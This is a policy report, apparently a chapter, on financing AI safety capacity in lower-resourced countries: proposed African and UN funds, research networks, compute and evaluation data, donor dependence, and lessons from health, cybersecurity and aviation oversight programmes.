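Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million for five years. A poorer country could start much smaller. As a rough guess, ten staff at $40,000 each, plus $200,000 for computing, travel and legal advice, would cost $600,000 a year, so a donor could cover five years for $3 million. The difficulty begins in the sixth year, when the government has to pay the salaries itself and compete with companies and foreign institutes to keep its evaluators. Kenya, which has a permanent team, has got further than most.

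A regional institute would spread the cost across countries. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes one for the whole continent, which would test models built in Africa, study the risks, advise regulators, form local teams to deal with particular problems, and try to secure enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. The paper also proposes a yearly forum of the African Union's 55 members to track incidents and negotiate with technology companies on their behalf. The forum's initial mandate would last at least ten years. It may matter more than the institute, which would have no legal power to make a company fix anything.

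The plan sets no budget, staff numbers or opening date, and its weakest assumption is that African governments would pay. The African Union adopted a 0.2 percent levy on imports in 2016 to finance itself, but years later fewer than half its members had introduced it. Outside partners have covered well over half of the Union's budget in recent years. An African institute would therefore probably start with foreign money. One of the proposal's 25 authors works for the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries, so at least one possible donor knows about the plan.

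Another part of the plan, an early-warning system, could do harm if misused. It would scan social media, messaging and radio for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, including in languages such as Oromo that companies hardly monitor. Benchmarks in at least 25 African languages would measure how well it worked. Journalists and peacebuilders could use the warnings to counter dangerous rumours. But a government could also use the system to find its critics, and the proposal describes activists' fears that governments in Zimbabwe and Uganda will use facial recognition for similar purposes. The designers would have to decide who sees the alerts before anyone builds the system.

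### A network of research groups

Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, thinks many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, so she wants to organise the researchers who are already there. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), she helped launch the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026, and it connects research and civil society groups in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Its other founding partners include a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance and ITS Rio, a Brazilian institute.

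The network planned five projects for its first year: multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms for incident reports, guidelines for public purchasing, better evaluation methods, and tests of whether AI gives health workers what they need. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what such tests might catch. In some local languages, the phrase for "my waters have broken" translates literally as "thrown away water", so a chatbot could miss a medical emergency.

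Research groups can start work faster than a government can pass a law, and they can criticise that government, but they have no power to demand records or switch anything off. Amir Banifatemi, of the technology company Cognizant, said at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe". Of the network's measures, the purchasing guidelines address this best, because a ministry that adopts them can refuse to buy a product that fails to meet them.

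Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how anyone could keep such careful work going across thousands of languages. The Masakhane African Languages Hub works on 50 of the more than 2,000 languages spoken in Africa. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, worried that several AI safety networks were starting at once and might compete. The UN's network of AI centres, which Guterres mentioned in Bridgetown, is another such network. Fourteen countries had nominated centres by the February summit, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, and Guterres counted more than 20 in July, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. Many of the nominated centres presumably existed already, so the network's growth doesn't mean that as many new centres were created.

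### Chips, data and the UN panel's brief

Researchers and developers across Africa's 54 countries have access to fewer than 1,000 GPUs, according to Gill, the UN envoy (reported in Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). That is far too few to train a frontier model, but it may be enough for testing. Lee and colleagues ran safety tests on four Korean models, each of which needed two to eight high-end chips. If a tenth of Africa's chips were of that kind and testers could use them, a dozen such models could run at once.

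The weakest assumption behind programmes that share chips is that safety testers will get time on them. India has one of the largest public schemes of this kind. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about 103.7 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years, and by late 2025 the scheme offered more than 38,000 chips at a subsidised price of under a dollar an hour. Start-ups and researchers who want to build models can easily fill that capacity. The regional pools proposed at Bridgetown could avoid this problem by reserving a small share of machine time for evaluations.

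The UN's scientific panel thinks governments and donors invest too little in data and its governance. Its November 2026 brief on capacity building describes three routes to AI capacity, according to Xinhua: a country can use existing AI systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build its own. All three require data, suitable computing power, skills, workflows and institutions. The panel concludes that data and its governance have the highest reuse value and currently receive the least investment.

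The safety work a country has to do depends on how it gets its AI. If it uses a foreign service, it mainly needs test questions and a good contract. If it adapts an open-weight model, it also has to retest the safeguards. If it builds its own model, it has to do everything a developer should do. Using a foreign service requires the fewest engineers, so most lower-resourced states should probably begin there.

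Data is valuable because the same questions can test one model after another. Suppose a health ministry wants 3,000 medical questions in Tigrinya, and each takes 20 minutes to write and check. At $15 an hour, the set costs $15,000. If the ministry uses it on six models, the questions cost $2,500 per model, and someone also has to spend about 100 hours reading each model's answers. By comparison, eight H100 chips cost roughly $250,000 at 2025 prices, and newer chips will soon outperform them. The questions also go out of date as medical advice changes, and they have to stay secret.

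Whether test questions stay secret depends on how the data is governed. African Next Voices, supported by a $2.2 million Gates Foundation grant, recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, at roughly $245 an hour. Developers can use the recordings to build speech recognition. Testers could have used some of them to check whether a hotline recognises what its callers say, but recordings that anyone can download are poorly suited to secret tests. A project like this could reserve a few percent of its recordings for evaluators at almost no extra cost.

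### Learning to use AI and learning to check it

Most of this money is meant to help countries use AI, and safety can get a very small share of government AI budgets. The IndiaAI Mission allocated 44 percent of its $1.25 billion to computing power, about 2 percent to datasets, and 0.2 percent, or roughly $2.5 million, to "safe and trusted AI". Canada's safety institute received about 2 percent of the C$2.4 billion AI package in the 2024 federal budget, and the oversight share of Brazil's AI plan is similarly small. These shares somewhat exaggerate the neglect of safety, because evaluators cost less than chips and other ministries may pay regulators from their own budgets. Even so, a safety allocation ten times larger would be only 2 percent of India's programme.

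In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". To leave the lowest tier, a country needs skills, computing power, data, the ability to reuse existing models, and a national strategy. It should also have a national AI centre to manage shared resources, lead training and take part in international discussions.

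Guterres's minimum capacity includes some safety aims, since he wants it to help officials write good laws and to support safe experimentation. But none of the five tiers requires a country to be able to test a model. Legal remedies for people harmed by AI appear only on the way from the third tier to the fourth, though a welfare office can start using a flawed algorithm long before then. The panel's November brief seems to go a little further, since UNIN lists the capacity to evaluate and govern AI among the things that decide whether a country benefits from it.

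Adding safety work to an already funded programme may be easier than funding a new one. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million project to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. One percent of that, $500,000, would pay for many test sets like the Tigrinya one and for people to read the answers, though the protection would mainly be local.

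### The proposed Global Fund

Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI as the main new source of money. In 2025 he suggested an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion, which would move a group of countries out of the lowest tier within two to four years. By February 2026 his target was $3 billion. In a speech published by the United Nations, he called this less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of the very largest companies. The fund would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and what he called inclusive ecosystems.

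A steering committee would run the fund, with members from donors, UN bodies, recipient countries and elsewhere. Independent experts would assess proposals. The fund would have fixed goals and close after reaching them.

No total for pledges to the fund appears to have been published. In September 2026 Mills still doubted whether the fund would ever have actual capital. Guterres was still making the case for it in Bridgetown in November, and his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it.

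Guterres counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small island states. Even a full $3 billion, divided equally among them, would give each only about $33 million, or $8 million a year over four years. If a country spent one percent of its share on oversight, the roughly $330,000 would pay two evaluators for four years at the salary assumed above. The fund could concentrate on fewer countries, but then the others would get nothing.

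Guterres lists several ways to raise the money, most of which still depend on willing donors. For example, large technology platforms could donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of relevant transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions. He compares this with a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, but governments such as France's required airlines to collect that charge. A platform that donated voluntarily would take on a cost that competitors could avoid.

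Bonds could get money to countries sooner. Donors to the vaccine alliance Gavi made legally binding promises to pay over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sold investors bonds backed by these promises. That nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. This approach works only if donors make such promises. Creditors could also cancel a poor country's debt if it spent the same amount on AI. This would help only countries with enough debt to creditors who agree, and the country's finance ministry would still have to find the cash.

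The fund would release some grants only when countries met targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. The Global Fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. A health fund can base its targets on the number of patients on treatment. For AI, the easiest target would be a published strategy, which 84 percent of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. But a consultant can write one in a few months, and the country might be no better at identifying a dangerous chatbot. A better target would require a team to find a fault planted in a test system, which would show that it can do the work.

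### Banks, foundations and companies

Development banks have far more money than the proposed fund, but they mostly lend it. A loan suits a data centre that can charge its users much better than it suits an auditor of welfare software, whose work brings in no revenue to repay the bank. Guterres notes that the poorest countries find it extremely hard to get private loans for AI, so they depend on grants, cheap public loans and their own taxes.

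Development banks may be more useful for the conditions they attach to loans. The World Bank already requires borrowers to assess the environmental and social risks of projects it finances. It could also require an independent test of any AI system in a project, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose, and include the cost in the loan. But a borrower could treat the test as a formality unless the bank published the results.

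Grants from foundations and aid agencies suit safety work better because these funders don't need a financial return. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and others announced £80 million for AI in development, with a focus on Africa. They aimed to help at least ten countries make sound rules for AI and to support university laboratories and African languages. Current AI, a partnership that supports AI in the public interest, began at the Paris summit in February 2025 with $400 million from governments, foundations and companies. It hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

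A grant can also end with little warning. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in July 2025 after cancelling most of its programmes. Even a sincere donor can leave an institute unable to pay its staff. The safest protection is probably to have several donors, so that losing one doesn't force the institute to close.

Large funding announcements are a poor guide to how much countries will receive. The Global AI Summit on Africa resolved in 2025 to set up a $60 billion fund. Guterres warned soon afterwards that many announcements of this kind had not identified where the money would come from. He calculated that even if the fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing from the recent announcements. He also worried about duplicated administration and pilot projects that nobody expands.

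Companies often give cloud credits, software or training instead of cash. These cost them less and teach people to use their products. Microsoft promised infrastructure investment and data at the launch of the Global South Network, whose members may want to test Microsoft's products. This support needn't bias them, but cash would leave them freer to change supplier.

### What China and the United States offer

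China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, with its headquarters probably in Shanghai. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published at the same time, calls on leading AI countries to help developing ones with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and datasets. It also calls for systems to test AI for risks and for countries to share information about threats. According to Mills, WAICO opened in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, mostly low- and middle-income, and emphasises technology transfer and development rather than safety.

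Chinese institutions present this as support for the UN. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by a Chinese researcher and a Cambridge researcher, calls for a UN-centred system. It criticises countries that use export controls for strategic advantage, and argues that such controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and make other countries less willing to cooperate on safety. China has since proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, which weakens the complaint.

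The American AI Exports Program is openly commercial. President Trump created it by executive order in July 2025 and told the Commerce Department to invite proposals from groups of companies for complete packages of chips, cloud services, data systems, models and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. One stated aim is to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". Each package must include measures to secure its models and systems, which gives the buyer some protection, but under the order sellers don't have to help the buyer build a team that can test those models and systems.

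Neither offer is mainly about AI safety capability. China's documents cover testing and training in more detail than the American order, which is more specific about what a customer will receive. It isn't clear yet how many evaluators either country will train.

### Influence and dependence

Critics say that donors use this support to buy influence or to make countries dependent on them. Governments have used other aid for influence. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by an average of 59 percent while the country held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Axel Dreher and colleagues later found that aid did less for economic growth when countries received it while holding a seat. So a donor's motive can affect the result, perhaps because a donor seeking influence cares less about whether the project works.

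A country that builds its own data centres through its own companies may still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*. The US government can also cut off foreign users' access, as it briefly did with Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

Donors can reasonably reply that almost every country depends on foreign chips, and that a country that refuses donated ones will still depend on them but pay full price. Countries can also use competition between donors to get better terms, or take chips from one and training from another. Guterres wants the countries that receive money from his fund to direct their own programmes, and the UN panel suggests narrow AI systems and adapted open-weight models as ways for countries to keep control.

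This reply is stronger for AI in general than for safety capability, because a safety team may have to criticise its donor. Even without any threat from the donor, an evaluator paid by Beijing might hesitate to report that a Chinese open-weight model helps with hacking. An evaluator who uses free cloud credits from an American company might be just as slow to publish a serious fault in that company's model.

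A contract can reduce the problem if the donor pays several years' money in advance, gives up any right to approve publications, and lets the team choose which models to test. A pooled fund would also help, though donors would sit on the steering committee of the one Guterres proposes. What the donor buys also matters. Servers need spare parts and software from their supplier, and a country may not be able to replace them if relations worsen. A ministry that owns its own test questions in Tigrinya can use them on both American and Chinese models, and neither government can take them back.

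## What capacity building achieved in health security, cybersecurity and aviation

Governments have spent decades helping other states detect epidemics, resist hackers and inspect airliners, partly to protect themselves. In all three fields, assessors score how ready each country is, so researchers can check whether countries with higher scores suffer less harm. Higher-scoring countries often do, but they also tend to be richer, and the link can weaken or disappear when a study compares countries of similar wealth. Almost all of the evidence is about protection within a country, and it rarely shows whether better oversight in one country made people in another safer.

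### Two scores for epidemic readiness

The International Health Regulations of 2005 require countries to be able to detect dangerous outbreaks, respond to them and warn others. Since 2016 the World Health Organization (WHO) has supported the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a voluntary check of whether countries have these abilities. National officials rate their own laboratories, disease surveillance, vaccination and emergency plans, and foreign experts then visit to review the ratings. Donors use the results to decide what to fund. In the mid-2010s the United States alone committed about $1 billion over five years to building these abilities in 17 countries.

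Jain, Sharp and colleagues collected 96 of these evaluations in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (2022). The median country scored half of the possible points, with medians of 75 percent among high-income countries and 37 percent among lower-middle-income ones. Countries generally did worse on responding to outbreaks than on detecting them.

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index scores 195 countries without requiring their consent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security compile it from public information. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* describes an edition with 140 questions in six categories, which include a country's political and economic condition as well as its health services. The first edition, published in October 2019, weeks before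 COVID-19 appeared, ranked the United States first.

### Scores and COVID-19 deaths

An early study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that the two scores were closely correlated (0.82), but that countries with higher scores had, if anything, reported more COVID-19 deaths per head by July 2020. In *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role*, Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 studies of the index and the pandemic. Most of the studies that looked at deaths found more deaths in countries with higher scores.

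Timing partly explains this. In a group of European countries, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation between scores and death rates of +0.52 early in the pandemic, no correlation by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021. Undercounting also contributed. Countries that test few people and register few of their deaths will report few COVID-19 deaths, and some countries with weak surveillance recorded only one or two in every hundred. Richer countries also have older populations, and old people were much more likely to die of COVID-19.

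*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for these problems one at a time. In that study's raw figures, a 10 percent higher GHS score was associated with 3 percent more reported deaths after 300 days, which was not statistically significant. After adding an estimate of unreported deaths, the same difference in score was associated with 7 percent fewer deaths, which was still not significant. After also adjusting for age, it was associated with 10 percent fewer deaths, which was borderline significant.

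*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) used excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond what a country would have expected in normal years, instead of official COVID-19 counts. It divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if COVID-19 had killed people of each age at the American rate. A ratio of 2 means twice as many deaths as American rates would predict. Across 183 countries, after adjusting for income, an index score 5 points higher went with a ratio 0.21 lower (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.37), or about 12 percent of the world average of 1.79.

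Ledesma and colleagues found this link using death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), but it disappeared when they switched to estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*. They point out that these other estimates rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, so under-reporting could have hidden a real effect. But where a country keeps poor death records, all three estimates come largely from statistical models, and if IHME's are too high for countries with weak health systems, that error alone would create the link. CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths* notes that some of the researchers also worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so they had a stake in the index.

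Because Ledesma and colleagues tested 57 measures, they set a strict p-value threshold of 0.0009 to guard against chance findings. After the income adjustment, the overall index has a p-value of 0.0015, which is above that threshold. Nearly all the measures that pass are about the general state of the country, such as government effectiveness and inequality, which a grant for laboratories won't change.

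### Was it just wealth?

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records and GHS scores, which avoids much of the dispute over models. Higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when they analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was no longer significant in most years. Most of the pattern came from the difference between the two groups, since advanced economies scored about 10 points higher on average and lost fewer people.

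Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect, and requiring good records left out most of the poorest countries, the ones donors want to help. Even so, this is the best evidence that the index mostly reflects wealth and what comes with it. Two of the six categories stood out when Jang and colleagues compared them all in 2021, allowing for economic group. Countries with better early detection, which donors can help improve, had fewer excess deaths, and so did those with a better "risk environment", the category for political and economic conditions.

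Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, analysed 47 islands and 142 other places separately. An index score 10 points higher predicted 26.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 people in the other places, but the score did not predict deaths on islands.

Some places did well because of what their governments decided during the crisis. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists five jurisdictions that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. Together they had essentially no excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, after adjustment for age, compared with 166.5 per 100,000 elsewhere. Four of the five are surrounded by sea, which made exclusion or elimination much easier. The United States, which had the world's best preparedness score, ranked only 41st of 57 high-income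 countries on Ledesma and colleagues' measure.

### Familiar diseases and one good save

Preparedness scores predict deaths from familiar diseases better than deaths from COVID-19. Jain and colleagues compared JEE scores in 91 countries with 2019 deaths from communicable diseases other than COVID-19. After adjustment for wealth, age, access to health care and other factors, a score 10 percentage points higher was associated with roughly a quarter fewer deaths. Higher scores did not predict fewer COVID-19 deaths at any point in the pandemic's first year. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* found much the same in 96 countries.

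Most deaths from communicable diseases come from long-standing problems such as tuberculosis, malaria and pneumonia, so this may reflect ordinary health care more than emergency planning. It is also evidence only of local protection.

The clearest case of a benefit abroad is Nigeria's containment of Ebola in 2014. In July a traveller from Liberia who had the disease collapsed at the airport in Lagos, a city of well over ten million people with flights to several continents. A private doctor refused to discharge him, and Nigerian officials set up a response modelled on the emergency centre they had built, with donors' help, to fight polio. Graduates of an American-supported training programme helped to trace nearly 900 contacts. Nigeria had 20 cases and 8 deaths, and the outbreak was over by October. The same epidemic infected more than 28,000 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

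Luck played a part, since the man might have collapsed a day later in a crowded market. But few doubt that a large outbreak in Lagos would have reached other countries, and some of the people and systems that prevented one were there because donors had paid for them to fight a different disease.

### What cybersecurity scores predict

The most detailed cybersecurity score comes from the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) at Oxford. Its Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model covers policy, culture, education, law and technology. Assessors rate a country on more than fifty points, each on a five-stage scale from "start-up" (1) to "dynamic" (5). By 2024, GCSCC had counted 138 assessments in 94 countries.

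Usually a small team visits for three or four days and holds about ten group discussions with officials, companies, police, academics and others. The government then reviews every judgement, and the two sides agree on the result. A government has a reason to argue for a higher stage, but the low scores suggest that the assessors don't often give in.

In the 2020 working paper *Cybersecurity Capacity Building*, Creese, Dutton and colleagues used assessments of 73 countries to test whether higher scores were associated with better experiences for internet users. The average score was 1.67, and 58 of the countries scored below 2. Two of the outcomes had some connection with harm. The first was the share of computers with Microsoft security software that encountered malware. A score one full stage higher was associated with a share about 5 percentage points lower, but with only 41 countries,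 the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points lower to 5 points higher. The second was the share of software that was unlicensed, which often misses security updates. In 40 countries, a score one stage higher was associated with a share 18 points lower, a statistically significant difference.

Unlicensed software is only a risk factor, though, and the study doesn't measure money stolen or hospitals shut down. GCSCC's *New Publications in October* summarizes the 2021 journal version and lists the reported benefits as greater use of digital technology and a stronger sense among citizens that they have a say in government. It doesn't mention malware or unlicensed software. So the most prominent cross-country study of the subject offers little evidence that cybersecurity capacity reduces attacks, and none that it protects foreigners.

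Richer countries score better. Wealth alone accounted for 44 percent of the variation in scores, and wealth and the number of internet users together accounted for 68 percent. Creese and colleagues adjusted for both when they looked at outcomes. That adjustment can't remove the effect of everything that comes with wealth, such as newer computers, and a comparison at one point in time can't show that the capacity came before the outcomes.

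Evaluations of donor programmes mostly count what the programmes delivered. For example, the 50,000 contacts with Ghana's cybercrime reporting point show that people use it, but not whether fewer of them lose money. *Cybersecurity capacity-building* (Creese, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) reports that there is little research on whether such efforts achieve their aims.

One study did measure harm that crosses borders, and it found that national anti-botnet centres, which help internet users clean infected computers, had no visible effect. In 2015 Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten tested the centres using data on the Conficker worm, which infected millions of computers from 2008. Security researchers had taken over the web addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions, which let them count the machines in each country for years. Countries' general level of technology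 and their use of unlicensed software explained much more of the difference in infection levels than the centres did. The centres were mostly in rich countries, so lack of money was probably not the reason. Internet providers may have seen little point in cleaning up a worm that was already harmless.

The study of website attacks and the Convention on Cybercrime found that enforcement has a somewhat better record, at least for the countries that do it.

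### Aviation audits and accidents

An airliner from a country with poor safety oversight can crash in a foreign city, so states have a direct interest in how good one another's inspectors are. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets common standards, and since 1999 it has audited whether states can enforce them. It also runs workshops, helps states fix the problems auditors find, and lets them hand some tasks to a regional body.

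According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, a state's score is the percentage of applicable audit questions that it answers satisfactorily. Auditors ask up to 790 questions about laws, staff, licensing, inspections and accident investigation. The average score among 159 states rose from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent in 2024.

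Individual scores changed much more than that slow rise suggests. In 89 comparisons between consecutive audits, 50 scores rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 fell, by an average of 15. ICAO occasionally changes its questions, which may explain some of the falls. The rest suggest that states can lose this ability nearly as easily as they gain it.

Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* reports ICAO's statement that audit scores correlate with accident rates, but gives no figures and no adjustment for wealth. A chart in ICAO's recent report shows fatal accidents since 1999 falling far below a projection from the safest earlier year. ICAO credits the audits "together with other contributing factors", including better technology, so the chart can't show how much the audits contributed. Flying had also been getting safer for decades before the audits began.

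Wealth matters in aviation too. Arnold Barnett of MIT calculated that from 2008 to 2017 one passenger died for every 33 million boardings in the safest group of countries, and one for every 1.2 million in the least safe group, which consists mostly of poorer countries. China is an exception. It was still fairly poor when its airlines had a series of fatal crashes in the 1990s and early 2000s. Its regulator tightened supervision and accepted training from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Boeing, and Chinese airlines then had no fatal crash from late 2004 until August 2010. Barnett placed China in the safest group. Its airlines were also buying new aircraft during this period, so better supervision can't explain all of the improvement, but a country evidently doesn't have to become rich before it can make flying safer.

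### Bans on unsafe airlines

ICAO can't ground airlines, so the pressure to improve safety comes from the countries they want to fly to. Since 1992 the FAA has rated foreign regulators, and if a regulator fails, its country's airlines can't open new routes to the United States. The European Union has kept a public list of banned airlines since 2006, and it sometimes bans every airline from a country whose regulator it doesn't trust.

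Thailand is an example of how audits, bans and outside help can work together. In 2015 ICAO publicly flagged a serious weakness in how Thailand licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand set up a new regulator, hired British advisers and relicensed its international airlines from scratch. ICAO removed the flag in 2017, but the FAA didn't restore its top rating until 2025. The advice was probably useful, but the government might not have taken it if the restrictions hadn't threatened tourism.

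A ban can immediately keep unsafe airlines out of foreign airports, but it protects passengers in the airlines' home country only if that country's regulator improves. When the EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, none of them was flying to Europe, and Indonesians kept using them at home. The last of these bans ended in June 2018, after Indonesia's ICAO score rose from about 45 percent to about 80 percent in three years.

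Four months later a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed and killed 189 people. Investigators found faults in the airline's maintenance and the crew's response, but a central cause was flight-control software designed by Boeing and approved by the FAA, one of the world's strongest regulators. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and many other countries did so before the United States.

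### Good laws, weak enforcement

Support often produces institutions that look right but do little. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, call this isomorphic mimicry. A government copies the outward form of a working institution elsewhere, which hides the fact that its own doesn't work. This suits both sides for a while, because the government gets its next grant and the donor can report a new law or agency.

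Aviation has unusually good data on this because ICAO scores laws and enforcement separately. These are the average scores for West and Central Africa and for the world.

| What auditors checked | Region, 2014 | Region, 2024 | World, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 67.9% | 82.6% | 78.3% |
| Qualified technical staff | 34.5% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Continuing inspections | 34.5% | 48.5% | 63.1% |
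| Fixing the problems found | 28.5% | 35.7% | 57.1% |

The region's laws are now better than the world average, but its ability to get safety problems fixed is far below average. Mimicry is one explanation. A more charitable one is that laws have to come first and are easy to write, especially when a state can adapt another country's. Inspections made real progress, improving by 14 points in ten years. But fixing safety problems, the step that removes the danger, had improved least after a decade of outside attention.

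Health scores can reward form in the same way. The JEE assesses whether policies, procedures and systems exist more than how good they are, as Jain and colleagues observe, and it gives even less attention to whether a country could expand them quickly. In April 2020 the United States had carried out nearly 4 million COVID-19 tests and Nigeria fewer than 7,000. Checking whether a laboratory can run a test would miss most of that difference.

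Costa Rica's cybersecurity capacity may have existed mostly on paper. The country set up a national response team in 2012, and in 2017 it adopted a national strategy written with help from the Organization of American States. In 2022 a ransomware gang still disabled its tax and customs systems for weeks. The attack doesn't prove that the team and the strategy lacked substance, since good defences sometimes fail, but they clearly weren't enough to prevent it.

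Pritchett and colleagues describe a second trap, premature load bearing, in which donors and governments expect far too much of a new institution and it fails. They estimate that countries like Haiti or Liberia will need many decades to reach even India's level of state capability, so programmes of a few years are unlikely to show real success. That estimate is for whole governments, and a single well-protected agency can improve much faster, as Thailand's regulator did.

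### Trained staff who leave

Aviation regulators train inspectors, and airlines hire them away. ICAO reports that 45 percent of states don't make sure that their aviation or accident-investigation authorities can attract and keep enough qualified staff, and cites industry pay as one reason. It calls the staff shortage the main obstacle to effective oversight. The shortage also prolongs itself, because a regulator without experienced inspectors has nobody to train new ones. Only 40 percent of states have a proper training programme for the inspectors who check that aircraft are fit to fly.

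Higher pay can help. Malawi had lost so many nurses and doctors by 2004 that donors agreed to raise health workers' salaries by about half and to expand training. Over the next five years the number of health workers in the main professions grew by about 50 percent. Because the programme raised pay and expanded training at the same time, nobody can say how much of the growth came from pay. The government also had to find the money for salaries when donors stopped. Donors often refuse to pay salaries for that reason and pay for courses instead.

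The field epidemiology programmes that helped Nigeria in 2014 usually train government employees, who spend most of two years investigating real outbreaks under supervision. The government benefits from their work even if they leave afterwards, and most graduates stay in their home country's health services. Epidemiologists also have fewer private employers competing for them than aircraft inspectors do.

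### Which lessons carry over to AI

AI safety programmes will almost certainly struggle to keep trained staff too, and the problem may be worse than in aviation. An AI company can offer an evaluator several times their salary for remote work, whereas an airline can offer an inspector a better salary in the same city. As in epidemiology training, AI safety programmes could have trainees start testing systems used by their own ministry in the first month. Joint regional teams would also help, because one resignation does less damage to a team of twenty than to a team of three.

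There is also a serious danger that AI institutions will look capable without doing their job, because a strategy and a launch event cost so little. Experience in aviation suggests starting small and judging a testing body by whether somebody fixed the faults it found. A new institute that has to assess frontier models in its first year could well suffer from premature load bearing, which means being given tasks before it has the capacity to do them. One that has to check a single benefits system might manage it.

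Other lessons from aviation apply poorly to AI because aviation's standards are so settled. Inspectors everywhere broadly agree on what a safe landing gear looks like, and ICAO took four years to replace its 2020 list of questions. Even at that pace, a third of states have trouble keeping their regulations up to date. AI changes much faster, and evaluators still disagree about how to measure many of the risks. If a country wrote today's test methods into law, they would soon be obsolete. It would do better to give the regulator general powers in law and put the methods in guidance that the regulator's staff can rewrite in a week.

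Health may be the closer comparison because its hazards change. Higher JEE scores were associated with fewer deaths from familiar diseases but did not predict which countries would cope with a new one. A country could likewise become good at catching the AI failures of 2026, such as bad medical translations, and still be unprepared for the failures that AI agents cause in 2028. General abilities seem to be the best protection. Nigeria's contact tracers were useful against Ebola because contact tracing works for many diseases. Similarly, a team that can quickly find and reach every user affected by a faulty service would be useful in many kinds of AI incident.

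In the early COVID-19 studies, the countries that looked hardest for deaths appeared to have the most. A state that sets up its first AI incident team should likewise expect to record more incidents, and a donor who treats the increase as failure might cut off one of the few programmes that work.

Market bans are harder to copy in AI. Thailand gave way because its airlines needed foreign customers, but a frontier AI developer can easily do without customers in a small country.

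The grounding of the 737 MAX is a more practical example for smaller states. Regulators grounded it in March 2019 without having analyzed Boeing's software. They knew that two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months, and they had the legal power to act on that. A health ministry with no access to a chatbot's weights could suspend the chatbot on similar grounds, provided someone had told the ministry about the first two patients harmed.

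## How AI safety programmes are measured

Aid evaluators distinguish three kinds of result. Outputs are what a programme delivers, outcomes are what changes in the institution it supports, and impact is what changes in the level of risk. For an AI safety programme, the easiest output to count is officials trained. Good outcome indicators are the number of evaluations those officials complete and the number that lead someone to repair a model or suspend a service. Impact would be the incidents that the country prevents, or contains sooner than it otherwise would have.

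Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. Trained officials may never test anything, and a minister may ignore a good test report. Even repairing a fault prevents no harm if the fault would never have hurt anyone. To show that a programme reduced global risk as well as local harm, an evaluator would also have to count harm in other countries.

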